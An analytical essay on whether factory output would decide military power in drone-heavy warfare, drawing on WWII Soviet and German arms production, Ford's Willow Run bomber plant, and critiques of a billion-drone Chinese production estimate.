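# Robot factories and military power: whether arms production capacity would decide the strength of automated armed forces

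## The claim that factories would replace soldiers as the basis of military strength

A state's military strength comes from the people it can put in uniform and the weapons its economy can make. Many writers on automated warfare expect that if machines come to do most of the fighting and most of the factory work, a country's strength will depend mainly on how many drones, robots and missiles it can build and replace, and much less on how many soldiers it can raise.

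Political scientists distinguish the forces a state already has from its latent military power, the resources it could turn into force. They usually count wealth and population as the main ingredients of latent power. Under the factory claim, industrial output would replace population. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, traced the importance of mass in battle back to the US Civil War and the arrival of mass production, and predicted that small, cheap weapons might come to dominate wars between great powers.

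Output would matter that much only under four conditions. Machines must do most of the fighting, or a shortage of soldiers will leave weapons unused. Machines must also do most of the production, because if factories need large workforces, population will still limit military strength. Armies must use up the machines quickly; if drones lasted for years, a state would fight mainly with what it had on the first day. Finally, rival designs must be close enough in quality for numbers to matter.

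A munition is a weapon that an army uses up by firing it, such as a shell, a missile or a drone that flies into its target. A machine is attritable if it is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many. A stockpile is what a state has in store when fighting starts, and surge production is a rapid rise in output above the peacetime rate.

### Who argues it

Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI at Google and on military hardware at Airbus, makes this claim in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He argues that if unmanned systems do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, military power will become the capacity to combine AI with robotics and build the result at scale. His reasons are partly demographic. By his account, China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050, Russia has lost roughly 1.4 million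 dead and wounded in its war, and Germany is struggling to find volunteers for an army of 260,000, so all three governments need machines to stand in for recruits. He also notes that Russia fired more than 50,000 Shaheds, a long-range one-way drone of Iranian design, at Ukraine in 2025, and he compares the demand for drones on modern battlefields to the demand for shells in the trenches of the First World War. Urbanski concedes that robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks, by a Stanford count, and that China's army has not fought a war since 1979. He thinks China is closing the gap, but his argument still rests on the assumption that unmanned systems will do most of the fighting.

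In a late 2024 post on his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith imagined a war between China and an alliance led by the United States. Both sides would use up much of their stockpiles in the first few weeks, and the contest would then depend on who could make more munitions and get them to the front. He adds in a footnote that the munitions must be roughly equal in quality, a condition he thinks China already meets. In his 2025 post, *The future of war is the future of society*, he expects machines to displace infantry because they get cheaper while soldiers grow more expensive. Soldiers grow more expensive as a country gets richer because wages rise and society puts a higher value on each life. Smith leaves open how such wars would be fought. If missiles can destroy any large vehicle cheaply, fronts will stay static and the only way to win will be to build more drones than the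 enemy. If lasers on tanks and ships can clear a path through swarms, armies may manoeuvre again as they did in the Second World War.

Feldmann and Keselman (2025) are much less guarded in *Factories First*, which starts from the premise that factories win wars before armies do. Feldmann is a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Keselman is an MIT lecturer and long-serving US Air Force officer. They estimate that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make one billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 percent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. Urbanski repeats a figure of nearly a billion and describes it as widely cited.

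The estimate is rough. Feldmann and Keselman give only those shares for China. For the United States they go through the parts one by one (airframes, motors, batteries, circuit boards, cameras) but leave out explosives, and at a kilogram each a billion drones would need a million tonnes. They also write that the parts for a billion drones would equal 1 percent of the 300 billion parts that they say American car plants assemble in a year. At ten parts per drone, the correct figure is about 3 percent. That is still small, so the error barely weakens the argument, but the billion-drone figure is based on spare civilian industry, not on a production line that anyone has run.

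RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), a note from a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that a civilian workforce of robots would already be a reserve army. A country that runs its economy on robots would own millions or tens of millions of them, and a software update would take the place of basic training. The note uses "army" to mean the capacity for one, and acknowledges that combat use would still require weapons, hardening and secure command links. It does not consider that robots sent to fight would stop making munitions, so a government would have to divide them between factory and front, as governments have always had to do with human workers. It could avoid this trade-off if robots built more robots quickly enough to fill both.

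In a 2024 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Carl Shulman described a world in which nearly all military power comes from AI and robotics, and a dictator no longer needs citizens to staff the army. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, add that a lead in AI and robotics could quickly give a nation a decisive military advantage if factories that build factories multiply fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more cautious, noting that even if a superintelligent system designed a missile shield, the speed of building it might still depend on a nation's existing industry.

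In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, takes a milder position. He lists drone-manufacturing capacity as one of four determinants of military power, along with AI capability, training data, and the political and organizational ability to use the other three. He calls this ability perhaps the most important. Ferguson discloses stakes in many AI companies, which may influence his expectations of AI but give him no obvious reason to rank organization above factories.

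### Stockpiles, output and the length of a war

Smith's scenario has an opening phase, in which armies fight from their stockpiles, and a later one in which they fight from current production. How long the opening phase lasts follows from a short formula:

days of supply = stock / (daily use − daily output)

The bracket is the net daily drain on the store. If output matches or exceeds use, the store never empties and the formula no longer applies.

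A state that has 2,000 missiles, fires 50 a day and builds 600 a year, or about 1.6 a day, would deplete its stock by 48.4 missiles a day and run out in about 41 days. With no factory at all, it would run out in 40. If it quadrupled its output to 2,400 a year, or about 6.6 a day, the stock would fall by 43.4 a day and last about 46 days. The fourfold increase would add five days, and even this overstates the gain, because it assumes that the higher output starts on the first day of the war. Starting with another 2,000 missiles would add 41 days at the original rate of production.

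The opposite is true when the fighting is slower and longer. Suppose the same state fires ten missiles a day for a year, 3,650 in all. With the original factory, it has 2,600 missiles to fire, including its stockpile, and runs out after about eight months. With the larger factory, it has 4,400 and ends the year with 750 left.

| Missiles fired per day | Supply lasts, building 600 a year | Supply lasts, building 2,400 a year |
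|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 days | 46 days |
| 10 | 239 days | 584 days |
| 5 | 596 days | no limit |

By the same arithmetic, the rate of fire that an army can sustain throughout a war is its stockpile divided by the length of the war in days, plus its daily output. For the state with 2,000 missiles and an output of 600 a year, most of the missiles it fired would come from its stockpile in any war shorter than three years and four months. If it made 2,400 a year, this would be true only of wars shorter than ten months.

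The claim about factories fits some weapons far better than others. American missiles cost millions of dollars each, and Ferguson says firms build only hundreds or thousands of each type a year. A war lasting a few months would therefore depend mainly on missiles already in stock. Factory output matters more for small drones. Ferguson puts Ukraine's use at 10,000 to 20,000 a day, and Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives about 10,000. At 15,000 a day, a stock of one million drones would last 67 days without resupply. The condition that armies use up their machines quickly therefore seems to hold for cheap drones in a long war.

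The formula leaves out several factors. Commanders fire less as the stockpile shrinks, an enemy can blow up depots, and a missile may take weeks to get from the factory to a launcher.

### The learning curve

Output also feeds back into cost. In many industries unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a regularity that economists describe with a learning curve:

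cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.5, every doubling cuts cost by about 29 percent and two doublings halve it. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve cost, which range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and from 1 to 10 for chemicals. Suppose a firm's drones cost $1,000 apiece and its cumulative output then grows a hundredfold. If cost halves every two doublings, a drone would cost $100. If halving takes ten doublings, it would still cost about $630.

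This matters for the factory claim because the bigger producer would pay less per weapon and could then afford to build more, widening its lead. There are two reasons to discount the effect in war. First, buyers order more when prices fall, so part of the link between output and cost comes from low costs raising output, and a government that orders more cannot count on the full saving. Second, firms cut costs by repeating a design, but Ferguson reports that Ukrainian drone makers now change their designs within weeks. Each redesign may lose some of the saving.

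### What would count against it

The strong form of the claim is that output decides wars between states with comparable weapons. Feldmann and Keselman hold this view, as does Smith for static fronts. The weak form is that output matters more than it did when people did most of the fighting, which is compatible with Ferguson's ranking. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also stays close to the weak form in *The Drone Supply Chain War*, where it judges that secure drone supply chains "may determine success in a crisis".

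A long conventional war in which the larger producer of comparable weapons lost would count heavily against the strong version of the claim. So would a run of wars that ended before new production reached the front. But the claim can be tested only if someone judges the quality of the weapons and the likely length of the war before the outcome is known. Otherwise, an advocate can always say afterwards that the loser's weapons were worse or that the war was too short.

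The most direct objection to the strong version of the claim is that quality matters more than quantity. An essay from the Hoover Institution, the research centre at Stanford, argues that drones will fight drones and that victory will tend to go to the more technologically advanced force. Feldmann and Keselman respond that an army defending about ten kilometres of front against a million drones would need some 278 one-megawatt lasers, each firing once a second. But 278 lasers would take an hour to fire a million shots at that rate, so the figure holds only if the whole swarm arrives within an hour. If the attack were spread over a day, a dozen lasers would be enough, provided none of them missed. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to how superior technology would fare against numbers.

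Skill in using a weapon can also matter more than the weapon itself. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that the effect of a new technology often depends at least as much on how people and organizations adopt it as on the technology itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used more systematically in the Second.

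The weak version of the claim is harder to test because it compares periods, so no single war can settle it. It would be in doubt if armies ran short of trained people first, leaving extra drones unused. The record so far is mixed. Drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, by Ferguson's figures, yet people still steer most of them. The Center for a New American Security's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones in Ukraine were mostly flown by human pilots and not broadly networked. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, described much the same in a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. China may be moving faster. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the state-owned electronics group CETC claims one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, but CETC made the claim on state television, and it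 is not evidence from combat. Drones could also cause most casualties without doing most of the work of war. Small Wars Journal carries the objection that land wars are about control of territory and people, and a drone that explodes on arrival cannot hold territory.

Nuclear weapons limit both versions. Ferguson sets them aside, and Smith expects the losing side in a war of production to face a choice between defeat and nuclear escalation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme view, in which robot factories could build thousands of missile interceptors for each missile an enemy launched. Nobody has the multiplying factories or the working interceptors this would require.

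The US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), judges that drones have added tactical capabilities in Ukraine without influencing strategic outcomes. This is weaker evidence against the strong version of the claim than it seems, because two sides that both build vast numbers of drones could cancel each other out, leading to deadlock even if output were decisive. Ukraine may also be a poor guide to future wars. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Future of War* compares the war there with the Spanish Civil War, which gave the great powers a glimpse of tanks and modern aircraft but little idea of what states with full-sized arms industries would do with them a few years later.

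## How the Soviet Union and Germany raised arms production, 1940–1945

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the two countries fought until May 1945 in the largest land war in history. Their weapons were broadly comparable, and the war lasted long enough for both armies to replace their original tanks and aircraft with new ones. The eastern front is therefore one of the better tests of whether arms output decides a long war. The Soviet Union built more weapons and won, although for most of the war it had less steel and coal than Germany and its workers were less productive.

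### Output year by year

The economic historian Mark Harrison compares the two arms industries year by year in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000). He took his German figures from the official Soviet history of the war and his Soviet figures mainly from the former Communist Party archive in Moscow. The table gives both in thousands.

| Year | Tanks, Germany | Tanks, USSR | Combat aircraft, Germany | Combat aircraft, USSR | Guns, Germany | Guns, USSR |
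|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 6 | 15 |
| 1941 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 22 | 41 |
| 1942 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 41 | 128 |
| 1943 | 10.7 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 74 | 130 |
| 1944 | 18.3 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 148 | 122 |
| 1945 | 4.4 | 22.6 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 27 | 77 |
| Total | 45.6 | 109.7 | 87.2 | 126.4 | 318 | 514 |

The tank columns include self-propelled guns, and the German figure for 1940 also includes armoured cars. Harrison leaves out weapons that Germany made in occupied countries such as Czechoslovakia.

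The Soviet lead was widest in 1942, when Soviet plants delivered four times as many tanks as German plants, three times as many guns and nearly twice as many aircraft. The lead also mattered most then. Harrison describes the war in the east as evenly balanced from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943, with the Soviet side losing for most of that time. By 1944 Germany had caught up in aircraft and was making a fifth more guns than the Soviet Union, but its armies were already retreating.

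Soviet tank output rose almost ninefold in two years, while German output took four years to rise eightfold. (Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), use the Soviet tank drive as one yardstick for future robot factories.) To compare the climbs more formally, Harrison fitted an S-shaped curve to the arms output of several countries:

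output at time t = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here t is the time in years from the wartime peak, k is the ceiling that output approaches, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and b, a negative number, sets how fast output climbs. Harrison estimates b at −1.80 for the United States, where car plants had switched to weapons, −1.32 for the Soviet Union and −1.01 for Britain. At those rates, American output would take about two years and five months to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and Soviet output about three years and four months.

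German output did not follow such a curve but rose gradually until mid-1944, which Harrison calls a comparative failure of mobilisation. The nearest fit had a ceiling 569 times higher than the actual peak, which is not a plausible estimate of German industrial capacity. Soviet arms output was within 5 percent of its peak by the end of 1942, about 18 months before Germany's began to level off.

Harrison does not think either the volume or the timing of Soviet output was decisive on its own, because Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States. In an earlier article, *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945* (1990), Harrison found that the Soviet Union made more munitions than Britain or Germany but far fewer than the United States.

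### How Soviet factories got ahead

Before the war, most Soviet arms plants stood in the west and south of the country, in the path of the German invasion. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, writes that Soviet leaders had systematically denied that an enemy might break through so far. In 1941 they had to move the arms industry, with its machines and workers, hundreds of kilometres east to the Urals and western Siberia, where they set up huge plants and new settlements in remote countryside. Harrison cites the historian Richard Overy's finding that three giant factories in western Siberia built two-thirds of all Soviet wartime tanks.

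The new plants took their labour, power, machinery and building materials from the civilian economy. At prewar prices, civilian industrial output fell by 60 percent between 1940 and 1942. Farm output fell by as much, partly because Germany had occupied so much farmland. Over the same period, arms output nearly quadrupled and defence's share of national output rose from 17 to 61 percent. Harrison thinks the government went too far. It left too little to feed people or replace worn-out equipment, and the economy "limped from crisis to crisis" until the spring of 1943.

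Arms output depended as much on which weapons the factories built as on the resources they used. At the start of 1944 Germany was making 42 types of aircraft, 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle, and 26 types of artillery piece, while the Soviet Union was making 18, 6 and 5 respectively. The Soviet army accepted less variety and fewer upgrades in return for large numbers of robust weapons that conscripts could use. The German army and air force wanted specialised weapons and kept changing the designs to match the latest technology.

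The narrow range of models led to long production runs. Between 1941 and 1945, Soviet factories built about 143,000 aircraft of 23 models. One plant built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, slightly more than German firms' entire six-year output of the Ju 88, Germany's main twin-engined bomber. But much of the Soviet industry worked on a modest scale. The eight longest runs accounted for three-fifths of all Soviet aircraft, and the other 62 runs averaged only 900 each.

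Weapons also became cheaper, as the learning curve would predict. Between 1940 and 1943, the prices the Soviet state paid for them fell by about 40 percent, while food prices on the open market rose tenfold. Harrison settles on mass production as his explanation by ruling out others, since he finds no Soviet advantage in industrial productivity, usable reserves of labour or prewar planning. He admits that the direct evidence is thin.

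Allied aid came too late to explain the surge in Soviet arms production in 1942. Most of it came through Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies without immediate payment, and included food, trucks, aluminium and machine tools. Net imports equalled 5 percent of Soviet national output in 1942, when arms production was already close to its peak, and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. These shares may understate the value of goods that Soviet industry could not easily make. Harrison thinks the increase in aid was necessary for the Soviet counteroffensive in 1943 because it eased the strain on an overstretched economy.

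### The dispute over the German "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of arms output, set at 100 for January and February 1942, reached 230 in February 1944 and 330 that July, despite Allied bombing. The historian Adam Tooze writes in *Chartbook Newsletter 25* that Speer spoke after the war of miraculous productivity gains that had come too late. Many historians accepted Speer's account.

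By that account, output rose because Speer reorganised production. He cut the number of weapon types, limited design changes, ended needless polishing and lacquering, and made firms share their know-how. The government also changed how it paid firms. Its old cost-plus contracts covered a firm's costs and added a percentage as profit, so a firm that spent more earned more. From May 1942 the government was to agree a price in advance, and a firm that cut its costs could keep at least part of the saving.

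Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, tested this account against the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They found that, years before Speer took office, the government had moved the industry to fixed prices (1937) and told it to concentrate on a few aircraft types (1938).

Productivity had also improved most before Speer arrived. At three of the firms, the average hours of labour needed to build a Ju 88 fell from 100,000 in October 1939 to about 15,300 in August 1941. Across all seven, output per worker grew by 17 percent in 1939, 9 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941, but by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. Budraß and colleagues attribute the early gains to workers learning by repetition, and most of the later growth in output to new plant and extra workers. Heinkel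 was an exception. The government kept switching its Oranienburg plant to different work, from complete bombers to wings in 1940 and then to a new bomber in 1942, and its output per worker fell.

The index also exaggerated the rise. Budraß and colleagues point out that Speer's officials deliberately chose two months of low output as its base. The officials also counted weapons from occupied countries and older aircraft that had only needed repair. The choice of base makes a large difference. In figures from Werner Abelshauser that Harrison reproduces, output per worker in German munitions plants fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, but by 1944 it was at least 60 percent above its 1939 level. Measured from 1941, it more than doubled.

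Scherner and Streb (2016) go further and argue that Speer and his statisticians created the apparent armaments miracle by manipulating statistics. They find no break in the trend in 1942, only a temporary slump in 1941, which they attribute to the short-term costs of moving work to outside suppliers and installing new equipment. Harrison's tank figures are consistent with this view. German tank output grew by 63 to 73 percent every year from 1941 to 1944, with no jump when Speer took over. Aircraft output rose faster after 1941, by 38 percent in 1942 and 66 percent in 1943, although part of the later rise reflects a shift from bombers to smaller fighters.

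Speer's reputation rests mostly on the last surge in production. German factories delivered 1,323 aircraft in February 1944 and 3,538 in September, after Speer's ministry and the Air Ministry had formed a joint emergency staff for fighter production. Tooze (2006) argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that even the simplest fighter took six months to build, so the new staff's measures could not have had their full effect before August. Much of the rise until July must have come from earlier decisions, above all the Air Ministry's recruitment of some 560,000 workers in 1943. Tooze relies on an Air Ministry report and concedes that the ministry had an interest in claiming credit. But Speer himself told journalists in June 1944 that the aircraft industry had recovered so quickly because he had transferred capacity to it from tank production.

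Tooze does not deny that German industry became more efficient. In an interview with Laurence Rees, he argues that any modern industrial economy achieves economies of scale when a government gives it one target at a time and moves resources as ruthlessly as Speer did.

Overy defends part of the older view in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). He accepts that productivity may have risen steadily but argues that Germany still made too few weapons for its resources. Britain, with a smaller economy, outproduced Germany in almost every major class of weapon from 1939 to 1942. Overy blames poor planning, constant interference by the armed forces and their failure to understand mass production.

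Overy and the critics are partly answering different questions. The critics have a strong case that Speer did not cause a sudden break in 1942, at least in aircraft, which made up about 40 percent of arms output. Budraß and colleagues warn that other industries may have behaved differently, and Speer had no direct control over aircraft production until March 1944. But steady growth does not show that German industry used its steel and workers well, and the comparison with Soviet output supports Overy on that point.

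### Why the country with more steel built fewer weapons

In 1940 the Soviet Union made about as much steel as Germany but mined only about three-fifths as much coal. The German invasion then left Germany well ahead in both, and Overy also puts it ahead in aluminium and machine tools. Soviet steel output fell from 17.9 million tonnes in 1941 to 8.1 million in 1942, and coal output halved, according to *Russian arms production*, a page on the hobby site WW2 Weapons that lists John Ellis's statistical survey of the war among its references. Yet Soviet factories built nearly four times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1941.

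The Soviet government raised arms production by giving the arms industry a far larger share of the economy. In Harrison's national accounts, arms plants produced 4 percent of national output in 1940 and 23 percent in 1942. Total output fell by a third, so the larger share accounts for the entire increase in arms production.

Overy and Harrison both reject the older view that Hitler planned for short wars and spared German civilians. By Overy's figures, military spending more than tripled between 1938/39 and 1940/41, and consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, about twice the fall in Britain. Yet these sacrifices produced few extra weapons. Early in the war, the aircraft industry took on 50 percent more workers but delivered only 15 percent more aircraft.

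Germany also put some of its effort into projects that took years to increase production. Between 1937 and 1939, 60 percent of industrial investment went into the Four-Year Plan, which aimed to replace imported iron ore, oil and rubber with domestic substitutes. Aircraft firms were building plants and training workers, which brought gains only later. The Soviet Union had done much of its building in the 1930s, and during the war it let its factories wear out without replacing them.

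A forecast of arms output in 1942 based on steel or coal would have wrongly put Germany ahead of the Soviet Union. Industrial size still mattered, since the United States had the largest economy and made the most munitions. But a government also had to take resources from civilians, its armed forces had to accept a few plain designs, and its factories needed time to learn how to build them. These requirements weaken attempts to infer future output from civilian capacity, such as Feldmann and Keselman's estimate that Chinese manufacturers could make a billion drones a year, though they don't weaken the claim that output matters in war.

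### Soldiers and factory workers

Both governments had to divide the same people between the front and the factories. The German army had drafted 5.6 million Germans by 1940 and 12.4 million by 1944. Budraß and colleagues think labour was probably the main bottleneck in the war industry, because many firms had too few workers to run a second or third shift on the machines they owned. Junkers, which designed the Ju 88, lengthened its working week from 53 hours to 58 between 1938/39 and 1940/41.

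German women could fill only part of the gap. They already made up more than 37 percent of the workforce in May 1939, a higher share than Britain or the United States reached at any point in the war. At Arado's aircraft plant in Brandenburg, 74 percent of the women in manual jobs quit in 1940. The audits do not record why, but the state paid soldiers' wives up to 85 percent of their husbands' former wages.

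Germany turned to forced labour. The number of foreign workers and prisoners of war in German arms production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners made up 11 percent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 percent in March 1944. Tooze estimates that at least 20,000 people died in the Flossenbürg camp and its satellites, where prisoners made parts for Messerschmitt fighters.

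The Soviet Union had a larger population than Germany but lost much of it to German occupation. Its working population, including soldiers, fell from 87 million in 1940 to 55 million in 1942, while the armed forces more than doubled to 11 million. Women's share of the industrial workforce rose from 41 to 52 percent over those two years, and by 1945 women made up four-fifths of the workers on collective farms, mostly working by hand without tractors or horses. Hunger was widespread. Harrison estimates that 52 percent of the working population was in uniform or supplying the war in 1942. That share fell to 42 percent in 1943, when Allied aid increased.

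Harrison counts 17.3 million people whose work supported the Soviet armed forces, including farmers, miners and railway workers. Only 2.7 million of them worked in arms plants in 1942, about a million more than in 1940, and most of the rise in the plants' output came from each worker producing more. Robots that replaced every arms plant worker would have freed fewer than one in six of the 17.3 million. Automation could have released most of this labour only if it had also reached farms, mines and railways.

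Armed forces could run short of trained people at the front even when they had enough weapons. According to Tooze, the German air force lost as many fighter pilots, killed or disabled, in the first five months of 1944 as it had in its entire complement, while aircraft output was climbing towards its record. Pilotless aircraft would have removed that limit, but each new fighter in 1944 still needed a pilot, and the average pilot survived only a matter of weeks.

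## Turning car and electronics factories over to weapons

In the Second World War, the United States raised its arms output faster than the Soviet Union or Britain, largely by converting civilian factories to military goods. In early 1942 a new federal agency, the War Production Board, moved the whole car industry to war work. It did this through limitation orders, which restricted what firms could make for civilians, according to *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, an article in the Security and Strategy Journal. Counting China's civilian factories as a military reserve assumes a similar switch, and the value of that reserve in a war depends on how long the switch takes.

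### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

At Willow Run, near Detroit, Ford built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by another company, Consolidated. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, according to the Ann Arbor District Library, five weeks after it received a contract for parts of the aircraft. The first complete bomber left the line on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months later. Edsel Ford, the company's president, had promised flights by May 1942, Business Insider reports. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", and problems continued into 1943.

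By March 1944, almost three years after breaking ground on its Willow Run plant, Ford was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. It finished its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944 and built 2,685 more before production ended in May 1945.

Tooling accounts for much of the delay. A B-24 bomber had 1,225,000 parts, about forty times as many as a modern car. To shape them, Ford needed more than 30,000 dies, the steel forms that press sheet metal into parts. That was equivalent to eight or nine car model changes. Designing the most important tools took 900 people working day and night.

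A die saves labour only while the part stays the same, and the army kept changing the bomber's design. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* reports eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and says later ones delayed or halted production. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that each change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited the plant in April 1942 and February 1943. Ford's managers blamed the delays on the design changes, but Truman wanted finished bombers. Soviet factories had less of this trouble because their army accepted fewer upgrades.

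Ford and the federal government had also assumed that workers would commute. By June 1942 more than 22,000 people worked at the plant, and a shortage of homes nearby made workers harder to keep. In May, federal officials had planned a town of 6,000 homes. By the end of August the War Production Board had cut the plan to 2,500, and state police had evicted workers who were camping near the factory.

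The economic historian Alexander Field argues that wartime conversion lowered productivity across American manufacturing because firms switched from familiar products to unfamiliar weapons and shortages kept interrupting the work. Such waste was common. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* describes shipyards that hoarded 18 months' supply of steel while steel shortages delayed escort ships. The War Production Board tried to track 36 materials, but the paperwork overwhelmed contractors and the armed forces ignored its limits. The board then settled for allocating only steel, aluminium and copper.

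The usual reply to Field is that long production runs taught firms to build weapons faster, as happened at Willow Run. Both can be true, since a plant can improve every month and still use labour and machines less well than the car factory it replaced. The comparison also depends on how one values a bomber relative to the cars that were not built. Even if Field is right, lower productivity did not stop the United States from making more munitions than any other country.

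### How long conversion takes now

In their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford's Louisville plant, for example, switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

These times come largely from car firms that kept making cars. Louisville's engineers and suppliers already understood the product, unlike Ford's bomber engineers in 1941. Production also takes time to build up after a factory opens, and Willow Run reached its peak rate 18 months after its first bomber. A small drone is far easier to make than a B-24, so a drone factory might well open within a year, but a plant for missiles or large aircraft probably would not.

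Even the faster conversions take a long time compared with many wars. The United States began to mobilise its industry 18 to 24 months before it joined the fighting. A country that started converting on the first day of a war would have to rely on its stockpile and existing arms factories for at least the first six months.

### Where the billion-drone estimate comes from

The estimate of a billion Chinese drones a year appears to originate with Feldmann and Keselman, who published it in July 2025 as their own calculation. They wrote about China's civilian manufacturers in general, but the wording changed as others repeated the estimate. *As China Builds Up Drone Capability* (Margaronis and Policarpo, 2026) quotes a Small Wars Journal report in which the manufacturers would retool "civilian drone factories", and Urbanski uses the same phrase in his RUSI commentary.

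The new wording makes the claim much harder to believe. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world built about 16 million drones in 2025, so drone factories would have to raise their output about sixtyfold. Feldmann and Keselman's own version also draws on the rest of Chinese manufacturing, and each part of it has to be tested separately.

Feldmann and Keselman calculate that a billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries, or 250 watt-hours each. They claim this is less than 5 percent of China's output, which would mean that China makes more than 5 terawatt-hours a year. Denain and Rivière put the whole world's output at 2 terawatt-hours a year, so the drones would take an eighth of it. China could still find the batteries, but other users, such as electric car makers, would get fewer. Feldmann and Keselman expect this to happen in the United States, yet they write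 that China could build a billion drones without slowing the rest of its economy.

Building a billion quadcopters a year would take four billion motors. Feldmann and Keselman think American suppliers could make a suitable motor for about $30 within a year. At that price the motors alone would cost $120 billion a year, while Feldmann and Keselman ask Congress to spend $25–30 billion on drones over five years. Chinese motors may be cheaper, and China makes 90 to 98 percent of the magnets in drone motors, by Urbanski's figures. But Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, warns that civilian demand for these magnets is already very high. Because China can limit exports, American and European motor makers would run short first.

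**Guidance.** The estimate assumes a cheap camera, which shows a pilot the target but does not find it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a more advanced module from the Chinese firm Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, which supposedly recognises targets by itself and fits a small quadcopter. But this is a small firm's sales claim, and the institute suspects that the firm wants army contracts. The claim is not evidence that anyone could make a billion such modules.

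**Warheads.** Car and electronics plants do not fill warheads, so a separate industry would have to supply the explosives that the estimate leaves out.

Denain and Rivière also doubt the total. They think that if demand jumped hugely at the end of 2027, world production of 100 to 200 million drones a year would be achievable three years later and 300 to 500 million would be ambitious, while a billion "still looks hard", partly because of propellers. A government at war might push its factories harder than this scenario assumes. But even 100 million a year would be about eighteen times what Ukraine uses, taking the middle of Ferguson's range.

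### What carmakers can and cannot do

Renault's drone work shows most clearly what car methods change. In July 2024 the DGA, France's arms procurement agency, asked the company to help make cheap drones in large numbers, according to *Choc des cultures*, a report from the AFP news agency on Boursorama. Six defence firms let Renault's engineers take their drones apart. The engineers first counted the screws and found 200 for a metre of wingspan. A former manager at the parts maker Valeo says in the same report that a screw takes four seconds to drive, while a clip takes half a second to fit.

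Renault then helped redesign Toutatis, a short-range munition from the defence firm Thales that can search for a target before it strikes. The new version uses plastic instead of carbon fibre, which a weapon that flies for a few minutes does not need. It has about 20 percent fewer parts and 40 percent fewer fasteners, according to Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, újabb autógyártó menekül a hadiiparba* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the Financial Times.

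It is less clear that car-making methods explain the savings on Chorus, a long-range strike drone that Renault is developing with the aerospace firm Turgis Gaillard. The DGA expects it to cost about €100,000, while comparable weapons can cost a million or more. Chorus uses a €15,000 piston engine instead of a turbojet costing €700,000 to €800,000, so it flies as far but more slowly. The engine accounts for at least three-quarters of the difference in price, and an aerospace firm could have made the same choice.

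The casting, machining, moulding, welding, wiring, battery-pack production and final assembly used for cars can also be used to make weapons. General Motors used its casting and machining to make housings for the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor fired by the Patriot air-defence system, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components Under One Month*. Lockheed Martin, which builds the missile, still buys the seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, from a specialist. In October 2026, American Machinist's *Lockheed Sends $14.7B to Boeing for Missile Seekers* reported a seven-year contract for seekers. Renault likewise builds the Chorus airframe but leaves others to fit the military equipment, according to Brussels Signal (2026).

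Military requirements also slow conversion. Auto.cz's *Automobilky hromadně rozprodávají a přestavují továrny. Budou vyrábět zbraně*, a Czech survey of conversions, lists strict certification, security checks on staff and different quality control standards. It also lists retraining thousands of assembly workers among the parts likely to be hardest.

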